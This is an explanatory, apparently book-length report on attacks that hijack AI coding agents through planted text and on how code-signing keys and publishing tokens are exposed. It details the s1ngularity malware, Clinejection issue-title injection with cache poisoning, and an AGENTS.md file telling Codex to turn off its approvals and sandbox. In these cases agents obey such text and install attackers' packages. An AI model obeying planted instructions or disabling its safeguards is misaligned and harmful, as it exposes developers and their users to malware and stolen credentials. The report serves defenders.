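In this example, narrower permissions help more than a shorter token lifetime. A one-hour token would have expired at midnight, which would have stopped an attacker who checked the results the next morning, but not a script that used the token within seconds. Its expiry also would not have removed an access key added at 11:05. And if the attacker had told the agent to do everything from Maya's machine, the expiry might not have mattered, because the agent could have used each new token as it arrived.

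### The s1ngularity attack

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool whose packages were installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner gives the Nx team's account in *S1ngularity*. The attackers opened a pull request with commands in its title, and a flaw in an automated job caused those commands to run. This let the attackers steal the token that Nx used to publish on npm. The malicious versions were available for four hours.

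Installing one of them started a script that collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. The script then looked for three AI tools: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts off and asked it to list files that might be worth stealing. In the first version, these included keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Finally, the script used the victim's GitHub login from the victim's machine to create a public repository and upload the stolen data, so the attackers needed no server of their own.

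In the s1ngularity attack, malware gave the AI tools their instructions, so this was not indirect prompt injection, in which an agent comes across instructions in a bug report, web page or other text while doing a developer's task. The attack therefore provides no evidence of how often agents obey such text. The malware script already had the developer's permissions and could have searched the disk by itself. Wiz suggests that using AI made the malware more flexible and possibly harder to detect, but also less reliable.

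Wiz and GitGuardian (2025), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, each counted the damage.

| Phase | GitGuardian's count | Wiz's count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from developers' machines, from 26 August | 2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories, about half still valid | Over 2,000 secrets, with more than 1,700 users affected |
| Private repositories made public with stolen tokens, from 28 August | 10,767 repositories containing 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid | Over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts |
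| A further attack on one organization, from 31 August | None given | Over 500 repositories |

Wiz and GitGuardian worked from different samples, and Wiz gives minimum figures, so the gap between 6,700 and 10,767 is not surprising. In GitGuardian's figures, the second phase exposed roughly ten times as many valid secrets as the first. Most of the damage therefore came from what the stolen GitHub tokens gave access to, rather than from the secrets on the developers' disks.

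The AI tools contributed little. GitGuardian found that only 95 of the 366 targeted systems produced the requested list of files, and says the tools refused many of the requests. Wiz's analysis suggests that there were other causes too. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, but some tools had no working login or had run out of credit. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the tool could read only its project folder by default. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. Wiz counted fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI searches exposed.

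The attackers rewrote the request twice during the attack. One version claimed that the search was part of an authorized security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. A request that was better written, or that looked like part of the developer's task, might have succeeded more often.

Even so, the case shows how much access an installed agent has. Where the search worked, the developer had already logged in and the AI tool could read the developer's files, so the search required no stolen password or flaw in the tool. Any program on the machine could use that access by starting the agent. The failed Gemini attempts also show that limiting which files an agent can read is useful, because the limit works even when the model complies with the request.

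Many of the stolen tokens worked for days. GitHub removed the repositories containing the stolen data, but more than 24 hours later almost 90% of the GitHub tokens were still valid. About 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, which reduced the share to roughly 5%. GitHub normally revokes a token automatically when it appears in a public repository, but the attackers had encoded the data, which probably prevented this. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organizations about the leak, and most had not known it affected them.

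### From one stolen token to control of a cloud account

Google Cloud reports that after the Nx attack, an employee at one company opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which triggered an update and ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it publicly, and an intruder was using the token later that day.

Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began searching the company's GitHub account and obtained credentials for a service account, an account meant for software. On the third day, the group used this account to request temporary credentials for the company's production systems on Amazon's cloud. The company had set up this connection so that its build jobs could deploy software without a stored password. But the role behind it could create other roles, and less than 72 hours into the attack, the group had used it to create one with full administrator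 permissions.

The attackers then read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all of the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed three days after the initial theft and quickly removed the attackers' access.

Google Cloud says a GitHub token limited to particular repositories would have reduced the attackers' reach. A token with an eight-hour lifetime would probably have expired before UNC6426 began its search, although it would not have stopped the first intruder on the day of the theft. The Amazon credentials were already temporary, but anyone who controlled the service account could request new ones. Google Cloud concludes that removing the role's standing permission to create administrators would have blocked the attackers at that point or significantly delayed them.

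## What does access to a signing certificate add?

An attacker with a signing key can make a program that computers accept as the publisher's own, even if the user got it from an email or a fake download page. A publishing token only lets the attacker release software through one account.

An attacker who can sign a program with a company's key still needs access to the company's download site or update system to deliver it to existing customers. Many update systems reject files without the right signature, so each kind of access is more useful with the other. An agent that prepares releases overnight may have both kinds of access.

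### How code signing works

Suppose Maya's company, from the earlier example, sells a desktop program. Signing a release and checking it takes five steps:

1. The signing tool computes a hash of the finished file, a short number that works like a fingerprint. With the common SHA-256 method the hash is 256 bits long however large the file is, and changing one byte of the file gives a different hash.
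2. The tool uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. In RSA, a widely used method, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is a pair of numbers, *e* and *N*. The tool pads the hash to make a larger number *h*, then computes the signature *s* = *h*ᵈ mod *N*, the remainder after dividing *h*ᵈ by *N*.
3. The tool attaches the signature and the certificate, which contains the company's name and public key. A certificate authority (CA), an organization that checks publishers' identities, has signed that certificate. A root certificate built into the operating system vouches for the CA in turn. Together these certificates form a chain.
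4. The tool sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of the current time.
5. When a customer opens the program, the customer's computer hashes the file again and calculates *s*ᵉ mod *N*. The result matches the padded hash only if the right private key made the signature. The computer also follows the chain to a root it trusts, compares the timestamp with the certificate's dates, and may look up whether the CA has revoked the certificate.

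Calculating *d* from the public key is impractical at the key sizes now in use, so an attacker has to steal the private key or make something with access to it do the signing.

If every check passes, the customer knows that someone or something able to use the company's key signed this exact file, and that nobody has altered it since. The checks don't show whether the company meant to release the file or whether it is safe. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and software makers, states in its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Code Signing Certificates* (2026) that a certificate identifies only the publisher, not any particular piece of software.

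The same rules' definition of a signature requires that it be made by means the signatory "can maintain under its sole control". Giving an unattended agent access to the signing tool undermines that sole control. Anyone whose text the agent obeys then shares it, and the resulting signature does not show that this has happened.

### Macs, Windows, Android and code repositories

For Mac software distributed outside the App Store, Apple issues the publisher a Developer ID certificate. The publisher also uploads each signed program for notarization, Apple's automated check for malicious content and signing errors. By default, macOS looks for proof of notarization when a user first opens the program. An attacker who steals the signing key therefore usually needs to get the malicious program notarized as well. But a job that prepares releases usually has the notarization credentials too, and the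 automated check may miss new malicious code.

On Windows, publishers buy certificates from commercial certificate authorities. Windows shows the publisher's name in some prompts, and its SmartScreen filter may warn about programs with little reputation. Ordinary desktop programs need no equivalent of notarization, so a signed malicious file can reach users without anyone outside the company checking it.

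Android developers create their own app signing keys without a CA. A phone accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed version, or with a successor that the old key has authorized. A thief with that key could sign an update that phones would accept, and no CA could revoke the key. For newer apps on Google Play, Google holds the key that signs the released app, and the developer has only an upload key, which Google can replace. An attacker with the upload key would still need access to the developer's Play account to release anything.

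Developers can also sign commits, the saved changes in a code repository, and GitHub marks a commit as verified if it can match the signature to an account. If the developer's commit-signing key is unlocked on the machine, the agent's commits get the same mark as the developer's. The mark is good evidence of whose key signed a commit, but it doesn't reliably show who wrote the change.

Build provenance is a signed record of the repository that held a package's source, the automated job that built the package, and the platform the job ran on. If users check the record, it can expose a package that somebody built on their own computer and published with a stolen token. It is less useful when the attacker's code runs inside the proper build job, as it did in the TanStack attack described below.

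### One key, held three ways

Suppose Maya's company runs an agent overnight to fix bugs and produce signed builds by morning. At 11 p.m. the agent reads a bug report containing an injected instruction and starts doing what the attacker wants. Maya stops it at 7 a.m. How much harm the attacker can do with the signing key depends on how the company holds the key.

In the simplest arrangement, the signing key is in a password-protected file, and the password is in an environment file so that the build script can use it. The agent can read both files and send them to an attacker within seconds. The attacker can then sign programs on another computer, even after the company stops the agent, and the company's logs won't show these signatures.

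The company could instead keep the key in a hardware token, a small device that generates the key internally and cannot export it. The signing tool sends the token a hash, and the token returns a signature. Tokens normally need a PIN, but nobody is there at night to type it, so the company stores the PIN in the build script or leaves the token unlocked.

The agent can't copy this key off the hardware token, but it can run the signing tool on the attacker's program and send out the signed result. The token can't screen out malicious programs because it receives only a hash, which doesn't show what the file does.

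Once Maya unplugs the token, the attacker can't sign anything else, which makes the token safer than the key file. But a single signature may be enough. If the attacker used it to sign a small program that fetches its instructions later, they can change what the program does without a new signature.

The hardware also helps the company identify the malicious files after an attack. Every signature had to pass through the company's own machine, so a log that the agent could not edit would list them. If an attacker steals a key file instead, they can sign files on another machine, and the company has no such list.

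The company's other option is a remote service that keeps the key in its own hardware and signs a release only after a named person has approved it from a separate device. The agent can submit the attacker's program at 11 p.m., but the request waits until morning, when Maya can decline it. A more patient attacker would have the agent add harmful code to the genuine release, which Maya might approve because it has the name and version number she expects.

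| How the company holds the key | Can the agent copy the key? | Can it sign now? | Can the attacker sign after Maya stops it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exportable file | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the certificate expires or the CA revokes it |
| Unlocked hardware token | No | Yes, as many files as it likes | No, unless other malicious software is still on the machine |
| Remote service with approval | No | Only if a person approves | Only if a person approves a request or a tainted release later |

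In each case, anything the attacker has already signed stays valid until the CA revokes the certificate.

The last arrangement is the safest, but its safety depends on what the person checks. Anthropic's August study, described earlier, found that people let most dangerous commands through in a long series of prompts. Releases are much rarer than shell commands, so an approver has more reason to look at each one. But a person can't judge a hash on a phone screen without something to compare it with, such as the result of a separate build. Similarly, a token that needs a touch for every signature prevents signing while nobody is there, but the person who touches it can't see what it is about to sign.

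### What the industry rules require

Publishers can no longer keep the private key for a Windows signing certificate in an exportable file, the worst of the three arrangements. Since 1 June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has required CAs to ensure that a publisher generates, stores and uses its private key in a suitable hardware module. A token and a remote service can both satisfy this requirement, so publishers have not necessarily moved to the best arrangement. Because the rule concerns where the key is, even a token left unlocked overnight complies.

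The CA/Browser Forum has also cut the maximum life of signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days, for those issued from 1 March 2026. Microsoft proposed the change in *Ballot CSC-31* (2025). Seven certificate issuers voted for it and two abstained.

A certificate issued just before the hardware rule took effect could have lasted 39 months, until the end of August 2026, so the last keys that publishers were allowed to keep in files under the old rules should now be out of use. A 39-month certificate issued in February 2026 can remain valid until May 2029.

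A shorter certificate lifetime limits how long a thief can sign new programs with a stolen key if nobody notices the theft. It does little about programs the thief has already signed, because a timestamp normally keeps a signature valid after the certificate expires.

These requirements matter mainly for Windows, because Apple issues Developer ID certificates under its own terms and Android developers create their own keys. A Mac or Android signing key can therefore still be stored as an ordinary file on a laptop or as a secret in a build job, where an agent could copy it.

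### Revocation and the choice of date

A CA revokes a certificate by announcing, through a published list or an online service, that computers should stop trusting it. The CA/Browser Forum requires this within 24 hours if the publisher asks for it in writing, if the CA obtains evidence that somebody has compromised the key, or if the CA has reasonable assurance that the certificate signed suspect code. A CA may delay revocation if a platform company such as Microsoft requests a delay because immediate revocation would cause widespread harm.

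Under the forum's definition, a key is compromised if an unauthorized person has learned its value or had access to it. The second condition arguably covers an attacker who used an unlocked token through an agent. If so, the company's certificate would still have to be revoked, even though the key never left the hardware token.

Revocation doesn't take effect everywhere at once. A CA may wait up to seven days between updates to its revocation list, and a response from its online status service may remain valid for up to ten days. A computer that relies on an old response could accept a revoked certificate for more than a week.

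The larger problem with revoking a certificate is that it can also invalidate the signatures on genuine software, which may include every release the company has made in the past year. To avoid this, the CA can backdate the revocation, and users' computers should continue to accept any software with a timestamp before that date.

Suppose Maya's company made releases on 1 February, 5 March and 15 March. The hijacked agent signed a malicious program on 10 March, and the company discovered it on 20 March. All four files have timestamps.

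| Revocation date the CA sets | The malicious program | Genuine releases that lose their valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March, the discovery | Still valid | None |
| 10 March, just before the misuse | Invalid | 15 March |
| 1 January, before any release | Invalid | All three |

For a compromised key, the forum says the revocation date should be the earliest point of suspected compromise. The more obvious date would leave the malicious program with a valid signature, because the program was signed before it. The attacker can't evade this by claiming an earlier signing time, because the timestamp authority supplies the time. Leaving out the timestamp wouldn't help either, since nothing would then show that the program was signed before the revocation date.

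The difficulty is knowing when the compromise began. If Maya's company can show that the agent first obeyed an attacker on 10 March, it has to replace one release. If the agent has had the unlocked token every night since January and nobody kept its logs, the compromise could have begun in January, and the company has to replace everything signed since then. Reliable logs can therefore save a company a good deal of money after an attack, even if they did nothing to prevent it.

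A second key theft could be much worse for a small publisher than the first, because it could leave the publisher unable to get a new certificate. A certificate authority (CA) may issue a replacement after one documented attack in which a publisher lost control of its key. If the CA knows of two such attacks, it must refuse to issue another certificate unless the platform company expressly authorizes it. The same applies if the CA knows that the publisher broke certain rules on protecting the key.

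### OpenAI's two certificate incidents

OpenAI had to replace signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. Neither incident was caused by a hijacked agent, but both show that a publisher has to replace its certificates even when hostile code only could have reached its keys.

On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a library that many JavaScript programs use to make web requests. According to The Hacker News (2026), they had taken over the maintainer's npm account, and Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. An automated job that OpenAI used in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of these versions.

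OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that that job had access to the certificate and notarization credentials for four products: ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser, the Codex app, and the Codex command-line tool. A fake copy of Codex with a valid OpenAI signature would have been an especially good way into developers' machines, because people install Codex to let it run commands.

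OpenAI blamed a configuration mistake with two parts. The job referred to an outside component by a floating tag, which can later point to different code, instead of a fixed version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a release that nobody had had time to examine.

OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably failed to steal the certificate, partly because of when the code ran, when the job loaded the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. It still replaced the certificate, hired an outside forensics firm, and checked every notarization made with the old credentials, finding no sign of misuse. These are OpenAI's own findings, but the notarization check is fairly strong evidence against misuse because Apple should have a record of any fake app that macOS would open by default.

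Mac users had until 8 May to update their OpenAI apps, after which older versions would receive no more updates and might stop working. OpenAI did not revoke the certificate immediately because that could have blocked new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. It had already arranged to prevent new notarizations of apps signed with the old certificate, so macOS would block a newly signed fake app by default, though a user could override the block. A Windows publisher that delayed revocation for several weeks could not rely on this kind of protection.

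The next incident began on 11 May, three days after that deadline, when attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices, searched for credentials in the internal code repositories they could access, and stole what OpenAI calls limited credential material. The affected repositories contained signing certificates, and OpenAI treated its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as exposed.

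OpenAI had begun to introduce protections after the Axios incident, including a minimum age for packages. The two devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. OpenAI again found no malicious software signed with its certificates. It re-signed its apps on all four platforms and gave Mac users until 12 June to update, after which it planned to revoke the old Mac certificate.

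OpenAI doesn't explain how a Windows key could be exposed through a code repository almost three years after the hardware rule took effect. A key file from before June 2023 could still have been valid, or the repository may have contained login details for a remote signing service. With those details, an attacker might have been able to use the key without obtaining it, and the hardware would have offered little protection.

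Windows users did not have to do anything, and OpenAI doesn't explain why either. The rules on revocation dates may be part of the reason, because they let a CA leave older, timestamped Windows releases valid. OpenAI says that on the Mac, revocation blocks new downloads and launches of any app signed with the old certificate, genuine or not.

Because of the two incidents, OpenAI had to run two investigations, make new builds for up to four platforms and force two updates of its Mac apps, with deadlines five weeks apart. No one has reported a malicious program signed in OpenAI's name in either incident.

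A company that finds an injected instruction in the history of an agent with signing access would have to determine, as OpenAI did in April, whether the hostile code or text ever reached the key. OpenAI could reach a tentative answer because its signing job ran fixed steps in a known order. A coding agent chooses its commands as it goes, so the answer would depend on how complete its logs are and whether the agent could have altered them. If the company can't tell, it will probably have to replace the certificate, as OpenAI did.

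### Valid signatures on hostile software

Signed malware is much older than coding agents. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş, 2017) studied signed Windows malware more generally and described attackers who stole publishers' keys and others who obtained certificates by impersonating real companies. The study predates the hardware rule, so it is a poor guide to how attackers get signatures today, but it established that valid signatures on malware were neither rare nor confined to spies.

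The TanStack attack was a newer version of the same problem. The malicious packages carried valid provenance records, which many developers had come to treat as a sign of safety. According to the GitHub advisory in OSV, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes, under the project's own identity and without changing its publishing job.

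SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how. SLSA is a framework that grades how well build systems protect provenance records. The attack had three stages:

1. The attacker opened a pull request from a copy of the project. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran the code in it with the trusted repository's permissions.
2. This code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that different jobs share to save time.
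3. When the genuine release job later used the cache, the malicious files ran inside it. They took a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The provenance records named the correct repository, job and branch, and the release job had been running when the packages came out. A check that each package came from the expected builder would have passed.

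TanStack used npm's trusted publishing, which replaces a stored password with a token that the build job obtains when it runs. AppSec Santa (2026) quotes the project's post-mortem, which says this arrangement has "no per-publish review". Any code that runs in the job can obtain a publishing token. The weakness resembles that of the unlocked hardware token. The attacker had no long-lived secret to steal but could still use the project's identity by running code in the build job.

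Provenance lets users reject a package that an impostor built from a different repository, or that a thief published from a laptop. It can't distinguish a legitimate build step from a malicious one, so it proves less than many users thought, but AppSec Santa goes too far in concluding that it is therefore no trust signal at all.

The records from npm reach only SLSA's Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and an authenticated record. Several reports said that the packages met Level 3, which would have been a more serious failure of the framework, but the SLSA project disputes this. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds, so that one build can't tamper with a cache that another uses or reach the platform's signing secrets. The project argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the poisoned cache. It has an interest in defending its framework, but the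 argument is sound, because the attack could not have worked as it did without the shared cache.

Isolation would help much less against a hijacked agent that can change the source code. If the agent gets a harmful change into the release branch, a Level 3 platform will build it as written and issue an accurate record of the build. SLSA states that isolation does not show whether the source code was written with good intentions. SLSA's separate Source Track records whether a change met the project's review requirements, and users can refuse packages that lack such a record. Refusing them would stop the agent only if it could neither approve its own change nor persuade a hurried colleague to approve it.

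The TanStack attack did leave one visible sign, because both runs that published malicious packages ended with a failure status after a test in the job caught a problem. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. A hijacked agent that released packages only after the tests passed would not set off that alert.

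An independent party can also check the package by building it from the same source on separate machines and comparing the results. In the TanStack case, the results would have differed because the malicious files came from the cache, not the source. This check would not detect malicious code that an agent had written into the source, because the two builds would match.

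## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Researchers staged most of the attacks described in the earlier sections. Confirming a real attack requires evidence that an attacker planted the text, that an agent read it and acted on it, and that the owner of the affected system had not agreed to a test. Records must also connect the agent's action to the text, because malware or a stolen password can cause the same damage. No public case up to December 2026 seems to meet all these conditions, but an attack on the coding tool Cline comes close.

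### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use as an editor extension or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort new issues in their public repository. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, reports that whenever anyone opened an issue, a CI job started Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and put the issue's title directly into its prompt. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and read web pages.

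The job itself had few permissions. As Rizwan (2026) explains for Cline in *Post-mortem*, it could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. The only secret within its direct reach was a key for Anthropic's service. Khan found a way from there to Cline's publishing tokens:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title presents installing a helper package as a necessary step before the sorting work. The package's address looks like part of Cline's own repository but leads to the attacker's copy of it.
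2. The agent installs the package. This immediately runs a script inside it, so the model has no chance to inspect the script.
3. The script fills the repository's build cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub makes room by deleting the entries that jobs have gone longest without using, and the script puts malicious files in their place.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the malicious files. They run inside that job and can read its tokens for npm and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions.

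A single issue was enough because GitHub now clears overfull caches immediately. Until 20 November 2025, it did so only once every 24 hours.

Anyone with the nightly tokens could also publish Cline's regular version. The two marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, not to one extension, and on npm the nightly and regular versions were the same package. Cline required a maintainer's approval for regular releases, but a thief with a nightly token could publish one without that approval.

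Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, where the agent ran his script in every attempt, though he does not say how many attempts he made. He had used the cache technique successfully on other projects, but he does not report running the whole chain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes him as saying that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

### The warning and the wrong token

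Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. Rizwan says the team checked an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

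The next day, an anonymous emailer claimed to Khan to have working Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces. Khan forwarded the claim, and on 11 February Cline replied, wrongly, that it had revoked every old token. Testing the old npm token would have exposed the mistake.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

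### What the unauthorized release did

The release added one script, which installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), only the file containing that script differed from the previous version. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorized one, 2.3.0, seven minutes later, after it had been available for about eight hours.

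The security firm StepSecurity detected the release at 11:40 UTC, according to the AI Incident Database. That was 14 minutes after publication, in the middle of the night on the US west coast. Most of the eight hours therefore passed after an outside company had spotted the problem.

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of affected people is probably lower, because automated builds and security scanners also download packages. At around 90,000 downloads a week, Cline would average about 4,300 in eight hours, so the count is close to ordinary demand. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so the script ran on some real machines. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were not affected.

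The advisory rates the severity as low, while OSV's database entry *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious code. The low rating is reasonable for the damage that occurred, since OpenClaw is legitimate software, but it understates the danger. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same script could have installed a program that steals credentials.

### How did the attacker get the token?

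Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traces the theft to a GitHub issue. On 28 January, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation service opened an issue on Cline's repository with an injected instruction in the title. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The issue no longer exists on GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site.

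The title closely resembled Khan's tests. Khan confirmed that his copy of the repository had been public until recently, so the attacker could have found the method there almost two weeks before Khan published it. The same account opened and closed more test issues until 31 January.

Khan separately found that Cline's nightly release jobs had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by Cacheract, his publicly available cache-poisoning tool. He considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

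| Claim | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|
| An issue title could get the agent to run a stranger's code | Established by Khan's tests on a copy, and Cline accepts that the flaw existed |
| Somebody tried this on Cline's own repository | Strong, because an archive preserved the issue |
| Somebody poisoned Cline's build cache | Fairly strong, because the failed jobs fit |
| The agent obeyed, and this led to the theft of the npm token | Probable, but Cline has not confirmed it |
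| Somebody used an exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0 | Established, and Cline confirms it |

Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker "could" have done with the flaw, then says that a third party used the token, but not how that party got it. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) nevertheless states as fact that the unknown actor exploited the same flaw.

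The issue-sorting agent is still the best explanation of the theft. The attempt came shortly before the failed jobs, and the agent had obeyed similar titles in Khan's tests. But Bargury goes too far in claiming "high confidence" for a reconstruction that dates the theft to the minute the issue appeared. If the attacker used the cache, the token could not have leaked until the next nightly job, about 22 hours later. Bargury also could not recover the script that the package would have downloaded, and the published evidence doesn't directly connect the account to the release of 17 February.

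Cline might be able to settle the question by publishing the agent's log for that issue. But its ordinary logs may contain less detail than Khan's, because he turned on extra logging for his test.

The attacker's motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, partly because it had just tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The harmless script fits this theory. But Cline had not agreed to a test, and a bug hunter would not normally install software on strangers' machines to demonstrate a flaw.

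### Cline's repairs

Cline removed the issue-sorting agent and says that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell. It also no longer uses the shared cache in any job that handles publishing credentials, a change that would have broken Khan's attack chain even if the agent had obeyed every injected instruction.

Cline's build job now obtains a short-lived credential for each npm release, so a stolen credential soon stops working. But the TanStack attack described earlier shows that malicious code running inside the release job can still obtain one, so removing the cache is at least as important.

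Cline now tests whether an old credential has stopped working, to avoid another failed replacement. It is also setting up a process for responding to security reports. Such a process might have prevented the release, since Khan's first report came almost four weeks before the suspicious issue. Rizwan's list of completed changes does not include Khan's advice to publish nightly versions under a separate identity.

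### What carries over to a developer's own machine

Some parts of the Cline attack depended on the CI runner. A stranger could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent's shell commands were approved in advance. On a laptop, the attacker usually has to wait until the developer asks an agent to look at the issue. A permission prompt or an approval classifier might then stop the installation, although the developer or the classifier could approve it if the address seems to belong to the project's own repository.

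If the agent did install the package, the rest of the attack could be easier on a laptop. Khan's chain needed the cache only because the issue-sorting job had no publishing tokens. A maintainer's laptop may have one in a file, where the package's script could read it immediately. An attacker's changes to a laptop can also remain after the agent finishes, whereas the runner was temporary.

The success rate Khan measured with Claude Opus 4.5 may not apply to Anthropic's newer models, which did much better in the benchmarks discussed earlier. But as in the 0DIN demonstration, the agent only had to accept one plausible setup step.

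### The file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. According to Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, no malicious code ran.

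Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes the file as a long document that resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. It contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings in a way that would install the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions would run the attacker's command in any project. David (2026) explains in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the file also contained instructions for Codex to start another session with its approval prompts and sandbox turned off.

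Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click, and TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume this is what happened. When the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they displayed a notification, while Brave asked for approval. The test confirms that this route is possible, but not that an attacker used it here.

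If Forever's account is accurate, it is stronger evidence than the Cline case that a real agent obeyed hostile text, because Forever caught the agent attempting the installation. But the account comes from a company with a product to sell, and no outsider appears to have examined the customer's computer. Oddly, the planted file used a macOS tool to start the installation, although David notes that the campaign behind function-color delivers Windows malware. The attacker may have been careless, or somebody may have been experimenting with a known malicious package.

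Forever then tested the file in an isolated virtual machine and says Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once. The researchers found that Codex refused a short request to install the package, so the file's length and dull tone seem to have mattered. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, which includes Downloads if the user has worked there before.

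For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, in which they presented a server they controlled as a company's internal gateway and asked Claude Code to send its requests through it. Each request contained the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account. Claude Code complied about 50% of the time, and in about a fifth of tests the researchers could also run code during the same session. They found Claude Code much harder to mislead than Codex, but the 50% and 90% rates can't be compared directly because the attacks used different files and had different goals. Help Net Security does not give the number of attempts for either, and no independent group seems to have repeated the tests.

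Forever also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. These customers are companies, and a large company would presumably count even if only one employee did this, so the share of developers at risk could be much lower than half.

Forever notes that operating systems already require approval before they run a downloaded program. An agent could likewise require approval before following a downloaded instruction file. Forever is therefore too pessimistic when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, on the grounds that an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed.

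### Other possible cases

Other reports meet some of the conditions for a real attack but not all of them.

| Case | Who prepared the attack? | Did an agent follow the text? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | An unknown account | Probably | A record of the agent obeying, and confirmation from Cline |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Unknown | Yes, according to Forever Security | Independent confirmation and the origin of the file |
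| False error reports | Tenet Security's researchers | Yes, at more than 100 organizations, according to Tenet | A hostile attacker |
| Missing packages in vendors' documentation | Pandex's researchers | Yes | An injected instruction and a hostile attacker |
| Malicious project file for Cursor | An attacker whom Google tracks | No, the editor processed the file | An agent that obeyed text |

Tenet's false error reports, described earlier, show that such attacks can succeed at ordinary companies, but not that criminals have carried them out.

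Software companies publish files called llms.txt to help AI agents use their products. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that Pandex, a group of security researchers, checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misspelled or otherwise out of date. An attacker can register a missing name and wait for an agent to install the attacker's package. Pandex did this with a harmless package, and the first machine ran it within four minutes. Agents at Fortune 500 companies ran it too.

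Pandex also found one case in which somebody had already used this method to distribute real malware, but doesn't report whether an agent installed it. Either way, this isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the software company wrote the instructions in good faith and the attacker only supplied the package. A person following the same instructions could also install it.

Google Cloud describes a malicious file for Cursor inside a folder called "coding-challenge". An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security company, verified the file, and Google links it to an attacker it already tracks. The file can run code when someone opens the folder in an editor, which makes it hostile configuration. The s1ngularity attackers used AI tools on victims' machines, but their malware started those tools directly.

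Attackers are clearly writing instructions for agents, though confirmed victims are hard to find. The security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, it found prompt injection or tool poisoning (instructions hidden in a tool's description) in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. The study did not measure whether any agent followed the instructions.

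### Has a hijacked agent signed hostile software?

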